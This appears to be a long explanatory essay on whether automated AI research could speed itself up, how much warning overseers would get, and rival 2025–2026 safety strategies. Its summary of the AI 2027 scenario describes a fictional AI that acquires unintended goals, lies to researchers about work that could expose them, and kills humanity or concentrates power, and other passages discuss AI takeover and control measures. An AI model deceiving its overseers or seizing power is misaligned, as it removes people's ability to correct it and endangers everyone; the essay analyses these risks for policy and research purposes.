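Waiting becomes much more attractive if the goal is the survival of humanity. Ordinary deaths are then no longer a reason to hurry, and the danger of delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) balances this danger against the risk from AI. In its model, the best moment to launch is roughly when another year of safety research would no longer reduce the AI risk by more than the year's risk from everything else.

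If the other dangers add up to 0.1 per cent a year, an initial AI risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. By then the AI risk would be just under 1 per cent. If the other dangers add up to 0.5 per cent a year, the wait is 14 years and the risk at launch is 4.5 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But he found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Sharing safety techniques with them could therefore backfire if a modest improvement led a reckless developer to launch instead of waiting.

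Medical progress without superintelligence would bring the two views closer together. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely such a slowdown is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If Kurzweil is right that medicine will start to outpace ageing in 2032, people now alive have much less reason to hurry.

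## 2025–2026: Would automated AI research speed itself up?

Bostrom's waiting times depend on how much risk safety researchers can remove before anyone launches a superintelligence. Those researchers would have far less time if AI progress sped up once AI systems took over AI research. The dispute between Thorstad and his critics left open whether each improvement in AI adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement. Data could help answer this, and in 2025 and 2026 economists and AI researchers tried to estimate it. Most studied only software improvements, because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

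### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995, long before he wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*. Applied to AI, it tracks A, the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure as efficiency. If new methods get the same results from half the computing power, A has doubled. With L for the amount of research labour and c for a constant, the model is

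dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes research only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about 24 per cent when the number of researchers stays the same.

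Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = C × A^(1+λ−β)

where C combines the constants. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, C × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls.

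Suppose efficiency is growing sixfold a year when AI takes over, close to the estimate Chan and colleagues use. The continuous growth rate starts at g₀ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79, and after t years it is g₀ / (1 − (λ−β)g₀t).

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after 1 year | 1.6 times the start | unchanged | 0.74 times |
| Efficiency gain after 1 year | 9-fold | 6-fold | 4.6-fold |
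| Pace after about 2.5 years | 10 times | unchanged | 0.53 times |
| Efficiency gain after about 2.5 years | 100,000-fold | 90-fold | 25-fold |

Swapping two plausible-looking numbers changes the result from a tenfold speed-up to a halving, although the outcomes still differ by only a factor of two after the first year.

The literature uses the letter r for two quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is the p in dA/dt = kA^p. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β, as do most papers that try to measure it. The two are easy to confuse because progress accelerates when either is above 1, but their values can differ. In the accelerating example, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5. From here on, r means λ/β.

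A high r implies acceleration, but how fast it happens depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the tenfold speed-up would take five years instead of two and a half.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either, because switching to AI labour could itself greatly increase the amount of research labour available. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands of people leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power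 to run than today's.

If the changeover multiplied research labour by only 100, in the slowing case from the table, the pace would jump to 6.3 times its old level and then fall to 1.9 times within a year. Efficiency would still rise about 370-fold in that year, more than three years' progress at the old rate. These figures leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which is the most serious objection to all these calculations.

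### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared the number of papers in each field, as a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

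The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval (the range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, given the model and data) is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress could quite possibly fade.

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total is

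4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

They therefore say AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way.

That date is less reliable than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They think the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio, r, is more trustworthy. But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is a more typical 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes about three and a half years.

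The ratio also has problems. Counting papers on language models misses work from other fields that these models depend on, such as residual connections, a design feature based in large part on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

They also tried a method that doesn't count papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while algorithms improved at 1.1, or about threefold a year. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget, they divided output growth by input growth:

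r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold of 1. But with the faster rate of algorithmic progress that Chan and colleagues use, a doubling every 4.5 months, the same formula gives 1.6. The estimate is too sensitive to this input to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

Chan and colleagues list reasons that estimates of r could be too high or too low. With a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower than the record suggests, because software improved while companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use.

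Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the efficiency of AI labour, with ever more copies of the same researcher, rather than the explosion in intelligence that people fear. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably change little. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, but nobody has a good estimate of how much research a smarter system adds.

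### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. In the appendix to their article, Ho and Whitfill consider a case where research combines labour and computing in the simplest way economists use, with computing given two-thirds of the weight. Adding labour alone then brings only a third of the returns. This lowers their central estimates of the returns from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the feedback loop.

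The size of this penalty depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. A careful researcher might need fewer experiments, or learn from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor should be good substitutes. This test gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

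But experiments also have to grow as the leading models grow, because a test that was informative in 2016 may show little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ again, this time using the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models as the input. The result was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

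Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

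They conclude that an explosion, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, is implausible if σ is below 1. But a limit can be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in which a company suddenly has an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but the same chips as before. Under one version of the formula, software progress would become about 30 times faster.

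The formula combines computing K and labour L into research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If K and L both start at 1, so does F. When σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) as labour grows without limit. The table shows this ceiling when both inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Greatest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|
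| 0.89 | about 325 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| close to 0 | almost none |

(These figures assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, the 32 becomes 8.) For a theorist, the important question is whether σ is above or below 1, but for someone planning safety work it matters more whether σ is nearer 0.8 or 0.5. A computing bottleneck that still lets research go 30 times faster offers little protection, whereas one that only lets it go twice as fast would leave institutions with something like their usual amount of time.

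A good reply to the whole objection, from people who expect an explosion, is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as well as increasing the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past algorithmic improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each doubling of A also doubles the number of useful experiments, both inputs grow together and the two-thirds penalty disappears.

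In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, the same improvements also make the largest models more powerful for a given number of chips, so the scale that experiments have to match rises just as fast. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether low-compute experiments on small models can show what will work in large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they don't know to what extent this works.

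To test whether automated AI research would speed itself up, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, or checking whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs still work in larger ones. The most informative tests would be as large as a leading company's own training runs, so very few organisations could run them.

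### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and expert-written examples. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having the model make many attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on those that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI system can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less well, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

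An explosion might therefore be lopsided. Ord thinks that even unlimited computing efficiency might not make a system good at work that nobody can score automatically. This would limit the danger in some areas, but alignment research could also fall behind the abilities it is supposed to control. It is easy to check whether a program breaks into a computer, but much harder to check whether a new model has the goals its makers intended.

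Some tasks in AI research may also resist automation. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks these are or how much they would hold back the rest. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields that help one another. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips, which help produce better software. Economic growth adds a second loop, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

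In their simulation, companies automate all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other fields, and the equations reach a singularity within six years. This is slower than the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate, but it depends less on software improving by itself. Bottlenecks don't change the outcome as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. In Thorstad's ten-hour example, the one hour that nobody could shorten capped the speed-up at tenfold, but the cap rises as the share of work that can't be shortened shrinks. The result therefore depends on how quickly the last tasks are automated, and that speed is an assumption of the model.

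Finally, some steps take time however many researchers work on them. The longest is probably the main training run of a new model. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding methods that need less training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time this can save.

The growth equation handles such delays badly. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. They find it more realistic but harder to fit to data.

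### Before automation is complete

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research effort by less than 1 per cent, so the feedback loop is weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models both stages. It represents AI progress as a network of causes and effects and gives each link an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect changes when the cause rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

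Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and each extra 1 per cent of effort eventually makes AI 1.5 per cent better. Multiplying the two gives 0.75, so each gain is three-quarters the size of the last. An initial gain of 1 per cent leads to further gains of 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 per cent and so on, for a total of 4 per cent including the first. If wider automation raises the 0.5 to 0.8, the product becomes 1.2 and each gain is bigger than the last. AI can therefore speed up research considerably for years without setting off an explosion, and then trigger one after a further modest step in automation.

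Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if companies add no more people or chips. They also find that the loops seem to be getting stronger. They separate "narrow" abilities from "broad" ones, because AI systems might become very good at AI research tests without improving much at other valuable work.

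In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the paper's authors called the calculation a very loose first draft. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They considered shortages of data, chips and experiments as possible limits, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

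They also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. In the first sense, a company can truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun even when the product of its elasticities is well below 1.

Several of these papers share authors, so their results are not fully independent. Parker Whitfill worked on three of them, and Tom Davidson worked on both the network model and the paper by Chan and colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that their data are weak. Still, Thorstad asked for a reason to think that growing effort could overcome diminishing returns, and their work changes the burden of proof he assigned by providing some direct evidence that it could, although the same evidence is also consistent with the opposite conclusion.

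### Fast growth without a singularity

Even if r stays above 1, progress need not head for infinity, because each cycle of improvement takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, and he proves that when progress comes in steps, it reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
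- The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any fixed limit.

If successive research cycles take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so no gain per cycle is large enough to produce a singularity. Even a small fixed gain per cycle is enough if each cycle takes half as long as the one before. How short the cycle can get matters most.

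Ord doubts that the length of an improvement cycle can get anywhere near zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. He suggests that growth during an explosion might accelerate while automation shortened the cycles, settle at a fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

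The process could still be fast. Li and colleagues found that, with a fixed delay in the loop, the total number of doublings eventually multiplies by about r in each delay period. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, a developer whose software has already doubled ten times would reach about 37 doublings a year later, an improvement of more than a hundred-millionfold. Progress would presumably hit real limits before then. But Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring many of the same dangers.

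Overseers can monitor the generation time. Each cycle is a chance to test a system before it helps build its successor. A minimum generation time would keep these chances from coming too close together, but it would not limit how much changes between tests. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

### How much warning overseers would get

Ord's analysis gives two reasons to doubt that waiting for signs of acceleration before responding would work. First, whether growth runs away depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a short stretch can neither confirm nor rule it out. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion, but they might fall below 1 next year. Second, tiny differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

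The choice of measure can mislead people too. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI system to complete it with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that a system's time horizon could go to infinity just by the system becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

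Li and colleagues calculated how long even an ideal observer would need to tell whether research is accelerating. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random intervals. The observer sees every improvement, knows the original pace and has to decide whether the pace is constant or rising by a known amount. With the central values that Chan and colleagues use, and if each improvement raises efficiency by 10 per cent, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements to keep the chance of either mistake at 5 per cent. If the explosion is real, that takes about 11 months, by which time research is almost three times as fast as at the start and the tenfold speed-up is only four months away.

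Li and colleagues emphasise that these are illustrations, and people inside a company might notice other signs sooner. But real observers see finished models and test scores, and have to guess how many improvements went into them. A law that takes effect only after someone has proved that progress is accelerating could easily come too late, even if it takes only a few months to implement.

The model also has implications for how developers should divide their effort. A company might promise to spend a fixed share of its AI labour, say a fifth, on keeping its systems under control. Li and colleagues treat this as a race between capability and oversight. They find that which one pulls ahead in the long run depends on how the returns to the two kinds of research compare, and that the share determines the outcome only in a borderline case. If methods of oversight improve only tenfold whenever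 capability improves a hundredfold, a bigger share narrows the gap at first, but the gap then widens anyway.

Any explosion would eventually end, so a larger share could still be enough to get through a short one. In a long one, safety would depend on finding oversight methods that gain as much from better AI as capability research does, or on holding back capabilities until such methods exist.

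## 2025–2026: Rival plans for setting safety priorities

Estimates of r don't settle whether automated research would speed itself up, but governments and donors have to choose what to fund before anyone knows. Over five weeks in spring 2025, three groups of writers published very different accounts of what to prepare for. One group expected a century of technological progress in a decade. Another described superintelligence arriving within three years. The third expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

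### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. Their argument doesn't need AI to improve its own software. It needs only that current trends continue until AI systems do about as much intellectual work as people:

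1. Total research effort, still almost all human, grows by less than 5 per cent a year.
2. The amount of intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount people can do.
3. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total will therefore grow at something close to AI's rate.

For the second step, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to several trends. The computing power used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year, and Anthropic informally credited improvements made after the main training run with another threefold gain. Developers were also acquiring more chips to run the finished models.

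Total research can accelerate suddenly. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year, rising by 5 per cent annually, and AI systems do 1 unit, rising tenfold annually. Total research grows by 14 per cent in the first year and 83 per cent in the second, then more than fivefold in the third. People could drive all of this growth themselves by buying chips and writing better algorithms.

In the standard growth model, ideas get harder to find, but progress eventually settles at a pace proportional to the growth rate of research effort. Sustaining ten times today's pace would therefore require research effort to grow by roughly 60 per cent a year. AI's contribution could grow far more slowly than it does now and still meet that rate. A stronger objection to the argument is that there is some work AI can't do or speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would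 speed up much more than particle physics or drug development.

They worry about speed because people and institutions would not accelerate along with the technology. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have made a different and much riskier decision.

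Many people who expect superintelligence treat alignment as the only problem that matters. If it fails, humanity loses everything, and if it succeeds, the aligned AI will deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute the second half of this. They list other challenges that an aligned AI might not resolve in time:

- new weapons of mass destruction, such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms
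- seizures of power by whoever controls the best AI, and ways to lock in one group's values permanently
- the rights of digital minds, if some AI systems deserve moral consideration
- races to claim resources in space
- new competitive pressures, and damage to people's ability to work out what is true
- missed chances to spread the new wealth and use it well.

They also leave room for challenges that nobody has thought of.

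### What can wait for better AI

People cannot prepare for everything at once, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three questions for deciding which problems can wait for a later, aligned superintelligence.

1. Will the problem arrive before the help does? An engineered pandemic might.
2. Will the chance to act close first? The earliest decisions about digital minds or property in space may set lasting precedents, and slow institutions need years to change. Some bargains also depend on ignorance. Rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards.
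3. Can action now change when the help arrives, how good it is or who gets it?

A problem can wait if the answer to all three questions is no. The third question makes some dull administrative work look urgent. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. Similar rules could prevent a government from using good AI advice when it most needed it.

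Their proposals follow from these answers. They want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no single group controls the best AI. They would support responsible politicians and company leaders, build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI. Lawyers and philosophers would start drafting rules for digital minds and space, and others would study the whole subject so that leaders can catch up faster when they have to.

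The test is more useful for sorting problems than for ranking them. Almost anyone campaigning for a cause can argue that a precedent is about to become hard to change, and someone with money for one project still needs to know how much each would achieve. The value of most of these projects also depends on alignment going well. If there is an even chance that misaligned AI takes over, a perfect law on space property is half as valuable as it would be if there were no such risk. That's a reason to give alignment extra weight, but it doesn't justify the all-or-nothing view, since a future under a dictator with obedient AI could also be very bad.

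### A scenario for 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming to speed up OpenBrain's own research, and China steals the company's best model. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a short summary of the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

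OpenBrain's systems acquire goals nobody intended, and its researchers catch one lying about work that could expose those goals. The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the company keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and aligns its AI. The aligned AI gives a small committee of officials and company leaders power over everyone else.

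The scenario was meant as a prediction and included no recommendations. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They have since moved their estimates both earlier and later.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 per cent. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

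The largest jump came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

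Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress had become almost twice as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by November.

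The evidence for the new dates is thin. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. METR concluded that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, but the public version of its study omits the detailed evidence. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.15, and most of the reason for moving the dates would disappear.

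### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its recommendation, "Plan A", as another scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The plan has three other unusual features: developers publish all AI research, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the great powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are computers.

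Publishing the research is meant to prevent the second ending of *AI 2027*, where a few people control everything. But if the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies would be ready to race instead of a handful, so the plan's safety depends on how well the agreement is enforced.

In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He complains that nobody has worked out the rival proposals in comparable detail, so their contradictions are hard to see. The complaint is fair, but a detailed plan can still be bad, and a story in which two governments cooperate for a decade does not show that they would.

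Since the November forecast, the group has wanted an immediate industry-wide pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also expect China could probably steal the method for training such a system.

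### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected its whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is minor. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

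They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, which requires people to learn new habits and organisations to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but took more than twenty years because developers could not let them crash while learning. Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

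Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, which is why the essay hardly discusses self-improvement. A system that redesigns its own software still can't shorten a clinical trial or persuade a legislature to change a law. They therefore wanted safety work to focus on how people use AI, and worried less about how fast its abilities grow.

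Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals had been slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group added that AI companies are the users who matter most for an intelligence explosion, and that they can use a new model for research almost at once.

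Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply mostly failed to address their argument. In their view, even if research inside the companies accelerates, the benefits and harms come when people deploy the results. That is a good answer for jobs and economic growth, but it works less well for catastrophes, as the two later conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A misaligned system inside a laboratory wouldn't have to wait either. Their case for safety therefore has to rest on controlling AI and limiting the damage it can do.

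Narayanan and Kapoor favour controlling AI with methods from ordinary engineering and computer security, such as audits, constant monitoring and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They think these methods can work without alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI remains near the human level, but compares relying on them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on a good password against a foreign intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. If they are wrong, their controls may fail when failure would do the most harm.

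### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal for catastrophic risks is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, lists their four kinds of measure: protecting democracy and civil society, building the technical and political capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

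Their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute describes what this would pay for. Security experts would use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools, power grids and small government offices, and would earn rewards for reporting them. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders better. Officials would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would test these defences for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Most of this would be useful even if no attacker ever used AI.

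The alternative they oppose is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. It relies on a single barrier. They argue that AI has no scarce ingredient comparable to the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, and that freely available models are only months behind the best. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to restrict more and more, perhaps including published research. Even then, a cheaper way of training models could break it, leaving people who had relied on it with few other defences.

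They also warn against building policy on one forecast, because protection against one future can make another worse. Keeping AI in a few companies' hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, doing so would mainly give those companies more power. Releasing models openly prevents that concentration of power but might also release something nobody can control. They don't think probabilities can settle the matter, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers count car accidents, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

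The AI Futures Project objects that the same is true of risks everyone takes seriously. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators considered a global COVID pandemic too speculative to act on. Uncertainty about whether a risk is real is not evidence that it is small. The group also says that most serious proposals would restrict large companies or bind governments by treaty, and leave open-source developers alone.

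Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies but rejects their reasoning. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. If it is unlike them, strong defences are even more important. The case for resilience therefore doesn't depend on their theory.

Its practical weakness is that it depends on so many people. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to improve their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well, and suggest that restrictions tempt politicians partly because the president can impose them alone. A treaty with China would also need competent government in both countries.

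Despite all this, the AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies". Both sides want AI companies to disclose more, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers to report incidents. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no concrete federal action, even on these measures.

### What changed by November 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan's tone had changed. In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

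In November the two joined Rishi Bommasani to launch a research organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. They place many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, in the group that sees the power but overlooks the obstacles. Others see the obstacles and want to preserve existing institutions as they are. STABL's founders want more work from people who take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

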